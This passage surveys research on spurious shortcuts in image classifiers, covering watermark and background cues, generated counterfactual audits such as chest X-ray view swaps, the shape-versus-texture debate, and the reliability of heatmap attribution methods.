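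The change on cartons is much better evidence. A mark that merely got in the way would lower accuracy on photographs of cartons, but accuracy on them rose for every model. The size of the increase is uncertain because the validation set has 50 images per class, so each image changes accuracy by 2 percentage points, and CLIP classified just six more carton photographs correctly. Li and colleagues also found carton photographs with watermarks in LAION, a collection of up to two billion images that researchers have used to train versions of CLIP. This could explain why much larger training sets haven't removed the shortcut.

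### When a model uses several cues

ImageNet models can use backgrounds and textures as well as watermarks. To study how such cues interact, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a model must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car stands in front of an urban or country background, next to an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each independently match the car 95% of the time, so there are only 0.25% of images in which neither matches the car.

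They compared ordinary training with Sagawa and colleagues' method for improving worst-group accuracy. That method needs labels for the spurious feature, and they supplied labels for the background, the object, or both. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to images with the same mix as the training data.

| Training | Wrong background only | Wrong object only | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
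| Ordinary | −15.3 points | −11.2 points | −69.2 points |
| With background labels | −4.2 points | −26.9 points | −56.5 points |
| With object labels | −31.4 points | −0.5 points | −54.9 points |
| With both sets of labels | −10.9 points | −3.6 points | −16.4 points |

Developers who used the background labels and then tested only the background would see its effect shrink from about 15 points to 4. They might conclude that they had fixed the problem, although the effect of the object had more than doubled. A model can therefore pass the test for one cue while relying more on another, so after any attempt to remove a shortcut, researchers need to repeat the tests for every other shortcut they know of.

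Testing cues separately can also understate the effect of each one. In the ordinary network, the separate accuracy drops added up to 26.5 points, but editing both cues together lowered accuracy by 69.2 points to 28.4%, well below the 50% expected by chance. When only the background is wrong, the object still matches the right answer and can compensate for the misleading background. Researchers who suspect several cues should edit them together as well as one at a time. Pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another similarly set two cues against each other.

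The results on ImageNet are less striking, because Li and colleagues count any increase in a cue's effect as a strengthened shortcut, and many of the increases are small. Training on pictures with altered textures raised the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs out of 50. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate final layer for each known cue, reduced all three effects in UrbanCars to less than 6 points, but it requires a list of the cues in advance.

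### New backgrounds for eighteen versions of CLIP

A generative model can put an object into a new scene with more natural lighting and edges than pasting gives. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi used one to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track, producing 33,000 images. They then varied each image's viewpoint, orientation, cropping and object size, for a total of 396,000 images. They tested eighteen versions of CLIP and similar models on this collection, called COVAR.

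For one standard version, accuracy on the new backgrounds was an average of 24 points lower than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. It includes the effect of anything else the generative model changed, because the comparison is with the original photographs. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that a drop in accuracy doesn't show why a model fails. For example, a model that labels a jaguar as a cheetah may have been relying on the animal rather than the background.

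They therefore classified each error. They grouped similar patches of the image into clusters and blocked the model's attention to one cluster at a time. Like dropping tokens, this avoids painting over pixels. The important clusters were those whose removal most reduced the match between the image and the predicted class. If these mostly overlapped with the background, the error counted as background-driven. For the other errors, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had confused two similar classes.

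| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Accuracy, different object sizes | Background-driven share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (DataComp) | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (DataComp) | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| ViT-H/14 (DFN-5B, 378 pixels) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

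The first two models have the same training data and almost the same accuracy on new backgrounds, but the background accounts for many more of the first model's errors. One likely reason is that the first model divides images into larger patches (32 pixels across instead of 16), which blurs small details of the object. Model size makes less difference. The largest models are more accurate, but the background still causes around 30% of their errors when the object's size changes.

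OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8% of images with new backgrounds. Background-driven errors were 15.6% of these mistakes, or 7% of all the images, while confusions between similar classes occurred on 21% of all the images. Attributing the whole drop in accuracy to backgrounds would therefore greatly overstate their effect. Background-driven errors were more common when object sizes changed, at 25% of images.

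These shares depend on the cluster method, automatic outlines of the objects and GPT-4o's judgments, any of which can be wrong. They also cover only mistakes, so they leave out cases where a model relies on the background but still answers correctly, such as when it names a water bird because of the water around it.

### Generated changes of X-ray view

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit with generated images can detect a shortcut of known strength. Their classifiers had to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The spurious feature was the X-ray view, either front to back or back to front.

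They selected training images from a US hospital's collection at ten levels of bias. At the lowest level, 9.9% of front-to-back images and 17.9% of back-to-front images showed effusion. At the highest level, they were 0.6% and 81.0%. Answering from the view alone would have been right for 97% of the training images at that level, compared with 88% for always answering "no effusion".

The audit had four steps:

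1. Train a standard convolutional network at each level of bias, five times on different splits of the patients.
2. Use RadCF, their generative model, to produce a copy of every test image as it would look from the other view.
3. Record the change rate, which is the flip rate for the effusion prediction.
4. As a control, mirror each original, shift it slightly or alter its colours, and record the change rate again.

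The change rate rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest, while the control stayed flat. The AUC on real images was between 0.72 and 0.84 at all ten levels. Xing and colleagues conclude that the audit detects shortcuts that standard accuracy measures miss. This is slightly overstated, because the AUC also tended to fall as the bias rose. But a lower AUC could have many causes, whereas a higher change rate suggests that the model relies on the view.

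The control images in the audit had ordinary distortions and never passed through the generator. The control shows that the biased networks weren't simply more sensitive to any disturbance, but some of the flips could still be responses to traces that the generator leaves. A stricter control would run each X-ray through the generator without changing its view. Xing and colleagues made such copies, which closely resembled the originals, but used them to assess image quality rather than as the control in the audit.

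The rise with bias offsets much of this weakness. The same generator produced the copies at all ten levels, so its traces alone should affect every level similarly, unless more biased networks are more sensitive to them. The 11% at the lowest level is therefore a rough upper limit on the effect of the traces. It probably also includes some real reliance on the view, since even at that level effusion was almost twice as common in one view as in the other.

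The generator may also alter the core feature. In a separate evaluation of RadCF, the view was changed successfully in 99.6% of cases, but an effusion classifier's output stayed the same in only 72.6%. Some of this discrepancy must come from the classifier's mistakes, since it would otherwise be hard to explain why the least biased networks changed only 11% of their answers. Still, a network that detected effusion perfectly could fail this test if the generator added or removed fluid.

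Sensitivity tests would be harder still. When Xing and colleagues used RadCF to add or remove effusion, 32% to 47% of the edits succeeded, depending on which of six public classifiers was used to judge them. A network might ignore such an edit because the fluid had not visibly changed. Radiologists could settle this by reading a random sample of originals and edited copies without knowing which was which. Researchers could then leave out the pairs in which the edit had changed the wrong thing.

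Generators can also introduce correlations. Sicker patients are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down, from front to back. A generator trained on such images may add other signs of illness when it changes the view. RadCF is designed to prevent this by separating the properties it can edit from a code that holds everything else about the patient. In one version, a simple readout could still recover the original view from that code with an AUC of 0.967, where 0.5 would mean complete separation. Xing and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out hidden confounding in the data.

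A second experiment tested whether adding generated images with the opposite view to the training data would remove the shortcut. A network trained this way could pass the audit just by getting used to one generator's images, so the experiment used one version of RadCF for the training images and another for the audit.

| Bias level | Effusion rate, front to back | Effusion rate, back to front | Change rate, ordinary training | Change rate, generated images added |
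|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.9% | 17.9% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 25.3% | 10.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 81.0% | 59.3% | 11.5% |

At the two higher levels, the added images greatly reduced the change rate and lowered the AUC on real images only slightly, if at all. The 59.3% has a standard deviation of about 20 points across the five training runs, but that variation is too small to explain the difference. The two versions of the generator have the same basic design, so they may edit images in similar ways. An audit with an unrelated generator would be more convincing.

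### Searching for cues nobody suspected

In all these tests, researchers chose the cue. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, let a program search for cues instead. Their tool, Detect, uses StyleGAN, an image generator with 9,088 internal settings, many of which control one visible property, such as the shape of the eyebrows or the direction of the light. It works as follows:

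1. Generate a picture, such as a face with glasses, and record the classifier's score for "glasses".
2. Estimate which settings affect that score most.
3. Change one of these settings at a time, in the direction that should lower the score.
4. Keep the settings that lower the score by more than 40%.
5. Show a vision-language model the original, the edited picture and a map of the differences, and ask whether the glasses changed.

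Detect labels the setting as relevant to the task if the glasses changed and as spurious if they did not. The *relevance ratio* is the fraction of kept settings that are relevant.

Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that recognise glasses with more than 99% accuracy. For a ResNet-50 that they trained in full, 68 of 104 settings were relevant, a ratio of 0.65. For a vision transformer called SWAG, of which they trained only the final layers, 39 of 95 were relevant, a ratio of 0.41. They chose SWAG partly because it was reputed to resist spurious features. SWAG's score often depended on face width or the picture's exposure, while the ResNet's depended on features such as eyebrow height, clothing and frame style.

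The ratio only roughly measures how much each classifier relies on the glasses. It counts settings without measuring the size of their effects, and the search looks for changes that lower the score, so it provides little evidence about how the classifiers behave on ordinary photographs. Some of the labels are also debatable, since frame style doesn't determine whether someone is wearing glasses but is part of what glasses look like.

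The settings that Detect uses don't each control exactly one property. They score 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. When an edit clearly changed the glasses and also slightly changed something else, Chen and colleagues counted the edit as relevant, which could hide a spurious effect. To check the automatic judgments against people's, they collected 1,069 answers from 69 participants and used them to choose among several vision-language models. Ordinary participants can judge whether a face has glasses, but judging an X-ray would require a radiologist.

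Chen and colleagues also retrained the ResNet's final layer on a mixture of real and generated faces, and the model's accuracy on held-out generated faces rose from 93.5% to 100%. Unlike in the X-ray study, the generated faces used for training and testing came from the same generator, so part of the improvement may come from the model adapting to that generator's images.

Detect can find cues that no researcher had thought of, but only among the properties that its generator can vary. A generator trained on portraits would be unlikely to draw a photographer's signature in the corner, so Detect would miss that cue even if the classifier relied on it.

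## The dispute over whether image classifiers rely on texture

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and the texture of its fur, and a classifier could use either to find the right label. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether image classifiers use shape or texture. Both sides tested similar networks on edited images but reached opposite conclusions, largely because their tests measured different things.

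### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on images whose shape and texture pointed to different answers. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. These covered 16 categories, and the four networks in the study classified every original picture correctly. The researchers then combined the objects and textures using a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The best-known example is a cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

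The program made five images for each of the 256 pairs of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in total. The researchers left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. They then calculated:

Shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of images that a person or network assigned to the shape's category, and N_texture is the number assigned to the texture's category. Answers that match neither category do not count.

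| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The researchers had also tested the networks on simpler images, including black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these, but the training data contained no such images, so unfamiliarity could have caused the failures. The cue-conflict images look more like photographs.

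The preference for texture seems to come from the training images rather than the design of the networks. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

### Classifying from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, networks that cannot use the overall shape of an object. A BagNet scores each small patch of an image separately for every class and then averages the scores, so the position of a patch doesn't affect the result. A picture of five loose wheels could therefore score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

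A BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide, from images 224 pixels wide, had the right label among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that a network uses global shape. BagNets also used some plainly spurious cues. For example, they often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up.

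BagNets don't show that ordinary networks ignore global shape. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16 was still 79.4% accurate on images scrambled into textures, compared with 90.1% on the originals. But they found that deeper networks combined information from distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 did. BagNets also aren't purely texture classifiers, since a small patch can contain a shape, such as a flamingo's beak.

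### Suppressing one feature at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to tests that force a network to classify an edited image by either its shape or its texture. The network may classify by texture because it is more conspicuous in the edited image, even if the network mostly needs shape to recognise ordinary photographs. These tests also leave out colour.

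Critics had three complaints about the experiment itself. The textures included colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer also covered the background with texture, which gave the networks more of it to use. And people answered by clicking icons that showed the categories' outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The complaint about backgrounds has held up well. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background and found that shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. The icons probably matter less. Geirhos and colleagues told some participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but these participants still showed a substantial shape bias, and icons alone seem unlikely to have overridden that instruction.

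Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories, instead of setting cues against each other. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the networks and 20 people kept.

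| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, though modern training greatly reduces that reliance. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

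Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, so a crowd of bottles counts as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the outline of a part as local shape, and suggest that the networks in the original experiment may have relied on such outlines. Both sides could therefore accept that these networks depend heavily on small details and much less on an object's overall shape.

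Shuffling the pieces of the 6 × 6 grid doesn't test whether a model relies on global shape. The pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches would fit inside a single piece. Almost every patch that a BagNet reads would contain a seam, and its accuracy would probably fall even though it has no access to global shape.

### Preferring a cue and needing it

A network can prefer texture when the cues conflict and still lose more accuracy when shape is missing. Suppose a classifier uses texture whenever the texture is clear, and otherwise falls back on shape. If neither is clear, it gets the answer wrong. It sees 100 ordinary photographs:

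| Clear cues in the photograph | Photographs | Correct without texture | Correct without shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Shape only | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Texture only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 50 |

The classifier gets 10 fewer answers right without texture and 50 fewer without shape, so it depends more on shape. Suppose we test it on 100 cue-conflict images. The shape is clear in all of them, and the texture, which covers the whole picture, is clear in 80. The classifier labels 80 images by texture and 20 by shape, so its shape bias is 20%, close to ResNet-50's 22%.

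Both results are correct for the same classifier because the tests measure different kinds of reliance. The cue-conflict test measures whether texture decides the answer when shape and texture disagree, while the suppression test measures whether the classifier needs a cue to do well on ordinary photographs.

Defenders of the original test can reply that a shortcut does the most damage when the cue is present and misleading, as when someone photographs a sofa with a zebra print. The classifier in the example is right 90% of the time without texture, but a misleading texture would make it wrong on 80% of the conflict images. A suppression test leaves the other cues in place, and these can compensate for the missing one, much as the right object beside a car partly made up for the wrong background in UrbanCars.

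A preference for texture is not necessarily a shortcut. Skin texture is a real feature of elephants, so it is spurious mainly in the sense that people intended the classifier to recognise the whole object.

### Making the suppressions equally strong

The suppression test has its own problem, because a larger drop in accuracy may only mean that the edit did more damage. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of the edges and fine detail survived their edits. Shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left 18% on their shape measure, while the smoothing filter left 52% on their texture measure. The basic ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after this shuffling and 80% after smoothing, but the shuffling was the stronger edit. With a 3 × 3 grid, the network kept 83%, about the same as after smoothing.

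Shuffling also adds straight seams between the pieces. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled image onto the original without moving any pieces. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the seams alone and 0.07 with real shuffling. The seams account for a large part of the drop, but shuffling clearly lowers the score further. The seams also break up some of the real outlines, so even this control disturbs shape a little.

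Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the strength of the edits. They described each image with a fixed set of handcrafted measurements and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories:

J = (spread between the category averages) / (spread within the categories)

Damage = 1 − J_edited / J_original

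Researchers blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to disrupt shape, then compared edits that did similar damage, as measured by the drop in J. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. All five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

This reverses the ranking, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Jiang and colleagues both matched the damage and replaced shuffling with warping, so either change could have contributed to the reversal. Blur also harms shape, leaving only 57% on one of their measures, which compares the edges in the edited and original images. And the handcrafted measurements may miss information that a network uses, so two edits with the same damage score could still remove different amounts of it.

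### What the shape-bias score hides

Because shape bias is a ratio, it can rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of one model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures and another that identifies 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%.

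The shape-bias score also depends on which labels a network can choose. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. When Kim and colleagues allowed only the categories in the test, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. These averages would give a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second. People also had trouble with the images. Their agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

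Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows clean shapes and textures separately and scores how highly a model ranks the right label for each. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original test. The researchers chose categories whose shapes or textures are easy to recognise and aimed for similar accuracy on both, which may partly explain the even score. Recognising an isolated texture is also different from classifying by texture when it conflicts with shape.

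Doshi and colleagues tested shape without reference to texture. They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures from nine animal categories. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly, which would happen about 1% of the time by guessing. Because the pieces are the same, a model can succeed only by using their arrangement. Features at the joins could in principle reveal the category, but BagNets, which could use those features, scored only 1% to 6%.

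An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 17%. Training on repainted images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. The retrained ResNet-50's 81% shape bias is therefore good evidence that it stopped following texture, but much weaker evidence that it learned to recognise whole shapes.

### Newer models

Some newer networks do much better on the rearranged animals. Doshi and colleagues compared two vision transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy, around 75%. The one trained on labels scored 24%, while SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, scored 78%. The best models came close to human performance. Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in DINOv2, which trains without labels, and in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Newer training doesn't always have this effect, though. In the 2026 study *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*,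 standard image networks still mostly followed texture, while language guidance during training shifted them towards shape.

Vision-language models fall between the early networks and people in shape bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave them the original cue-conflict images with multiple-choice questions and found shape biases from 53% to 74%. Rewording the question moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, but had little effect on how often it recognised one of the two cues. Instructions also affect people, but those told to ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

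*BareBones* (2026) tested 26 vision-language models on images with no colour or texture and reported a collapse in performance, which it linked to texture bias. The models could also have failed because such images were unfamiliar, a problem that cue-conflict images were meant to avoid.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested current open models on seven other conflicts. The one most similar to shape against texture combined the coarse pattern of one picture with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse pattern 80% of the time, compared with 42% to 60% for four of the models. Asking one of these four, Gemma-4-12B, for the coarse pattern raised its rate only from 44% to 57%.

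When a word was written across an object, the same model chose the word 7% of the time under a neutral question and 99% of the time when asked for the text. A low score under one question therefore doesn't show that a model can't use a cue. For several of the cues that the model still didn't use when prompted, simple readouts could recover little about the cue from the image information passed to the language model, so rewording the question may not be enough to make the model use them.

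## Heatmaps of important image regions

Most of the tests so far require choosing a cue in advance, whereas a heatmap can help researchers find a cue that nobody had thought of. A heatmap usually shows a score for each pixel or region as a colour over the picture. If the heatmap for a photograph of a horse is brightest in an empty corner, researchers know to examine that corner next.

### How heatmaps are made

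Let S(x) be the model's score for one class on image x, and let xⱼ be the value of pixel j. Some methods also need a baseline image x̄, often completely black, to represent the absence of any content. Three common ways to score pixel j are:

Gradient map: Gⱼ = ∂S(x)/∂xⱼ

Occlusion: Oⱼ = S(x) − S(x with xⱼ replaced by x̄ⱼ)

Integrated gradients: IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

The gradient measures how quickly the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Occlusion measures the effect of replacing the pixel, or more often a whole patch. Integrated gradients fades the image in from the baseline and adds up the gradients along the way.

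These methods can disagree. Suppose a classifier's score equals the brightness of a tag in the corner until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If the tag has a brightness of 2, the gradient is 0, because making the tag slightly brighter or darker would not change the score. Occlusion and integrated gradients both give 1, because the score would fall to 0 without the tag. Occlusion can miss a cue that extends beyond the covered patch, which is the same weakness as dropping one token at a time.

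Three other methods are common. Grad-CAM weights the activation maps in a network's last convolutional layer by how strongly they affect the class score, then adds them up to make a coarse heatmap. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the other features. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that fed into it.

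Researchers use all these methods to test the same condition: if a model relies on the object, importance should fall on the object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, measured this with a ratio:

μ = (average of the positive scores outside the object's box) / (average of the positive scores inside it)

A low μ means that the heatmap is concentrated on the object, and a high μ means that the surroundings matter more.

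### The horse and the photographer's tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local patterns in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. The deep network was much better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1% compared with 60.0%. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photographs that contain the object above those that do not.) But on horses they were almost equal, with 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

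For one horse photograph, the deep network's LRP heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap mostly highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from the photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse. The deep network's output barely changed, so the edit had not made the horse hard to recognise. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence of reliance on the tag than the heatmap, but they do not show how much of the 80.5% came from it. Most horse photographs have no tag, so the classifier must also have used other cues.

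Looking through thousands of heatmaps takes a long time, so the researchers developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and divide the linked heatmaps into clusters.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate clusters, and a few values near zero followed by a jump indicate clusters that are almost separate.
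5. Show the clusters to a person.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse heatmaps. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the developers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

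A person has to decide which of SpRAy's clusters are shortcuts, for example by recognising that a tag is irrelevant to horses and that a rider's relevance is at least debatable. SpRAy compares heatmaps by location, so it probably works best for cues that keep appearing in the same place. A watermark whose position varied between pictures might not form a cluster.

### Sound models with importance outside the object

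Importance can fall outside the object even if the model uses no shortcut. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a simple example with two measurements:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here z determines the label and η is unrelated noise. x₂ alone provides no information about the label, but a model can subtract it from x₁ to recover z exactly. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so both look equally important. Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*.

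Similarly, a classifier that separates pale birds from dark ones in photographs might use the brightness of the background to correct for the lighting. Its heatmap would highlight the background, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned which backgrounds go with which birds.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises many popular methods for giving importance to suppressor variables. This criticism is only partly fair for shortcut testing, because the classifier does rely on the background and the heatmap shows this accurately. The mistake is to assume that a sound model would have no reason to use anything outside the object.

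Ignoring every feature that is unrelated to the label on its own would not solve the problem. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example of two features that have no importance separately but matter together. For instance, if the label is whether two lamps have the same colour, neither lamp's colour predicts it alone.

### Shortcuts that lie on the object

A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties the model uses. Suppose one classifier recognises gulls by their shape, another by their white colour, and a third by a watermark across the bird. All three could have heatmaps that fall entirely on the gull. To tell them apart, researchers would have to recolour the gull or remove the watermark. The watermark on ImageNet's carton images is a real example of such a shortcut.

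A heatmap can also highlight pixels that have no effect on the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the Grad-CAM-type methods they examined can still give that part positive scores. If an object were there, the heatmap would suggest that the network was using it, even though changing the object could not affect the output.

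### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied a necessary condition to the heatmaps themselves in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when researchers destroy that learning.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and made new heatmaps for the same pictures at each stage. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only the positive signals as it works backwards through the network, stayed the same even when all the weights were random. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

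With integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the bird's outline was still visible after several more stages. One reason is that the formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a bright object tends to stand out whatever the gradients are.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and someone looking at the heatmap could easily have thought the network recognised the digit.

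Some of the heatmaps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Since edges often belong to the object, such a heatmap would seem to confirm that almost any classifier was using the object, so it would have very little severity as a test for shortcuts.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these checks depend on the images used. If a photograph contains a single prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version. Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure therefore doesn't prove that its heatmaps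 are always useless, but it does show that they can look convincing even when the network's weights are random.

A method can also pass the checks and still be inaccurate. Grad-CAM, for example, passed the original checks but can highlight parts of an image that a network cannot use.

### What a score cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some heatmap scores can be no better than guessing for certain questions about a model. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

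- *Completeness* means that the scores of all the features add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- *Linearity* means that if the model simply adds together separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let f(x) = ax² − x, and suppose we want to explain the output at x = 1. The baseline is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half, so the average baseline output is 0.64a. By completeness, the score must be:

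f(1) − 0.64a = (a − 1) − 0.64a = 0.36a − 1

The slope of f at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which shows what a small change in the feature would really do.

| a | Score | Slope at x = 1 | Natural but wrong reading of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.82 | 0 | The output is sensitive to small changes in x |
| 1 | −0.64 | 1 | Increasing x lowers the output |
| 2.78 | 0 | 4.56 | The model ignores x |

The score goes wrong because it depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may differ from how it behaves near the image. Bilodeau and colleagues drew *a* at random from a standard normal distribution and proved that, for functions of this kind and suitable baselines, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For the baseline here, it has the wrong sign about 31% of the time.

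Their main theorem concerns any test that uses only such a score to decide between two ways a model might behave near an image, such as ignoring a watermark or responding to it. Let the sensitivity be the probability of detecting a model that responds, and the specificity the probability of clearing a model that does not, each for the worst case. Then:

Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 50% for both, and no test based on the score can beat that trade-off. The theorem assumes that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including piecewise linear ones, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Neural networks and typical baselines meet these conditions.

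This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the scores are useless for the networks people train in practice. It also concerns small changes near the image, whereas someone testing for a shortcut often wants to know what would happen if a cue disappeared. If the tag were the only feature a model used, completeness would make its score equal to the effect of replacing it with the baseline. When features interact, the score and the effect can differ. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if it finds a horse, a tag or both, and 0 otherwise. If both are present, SHAP gives each a score of 0.5, although removing either one alone would not change the output.

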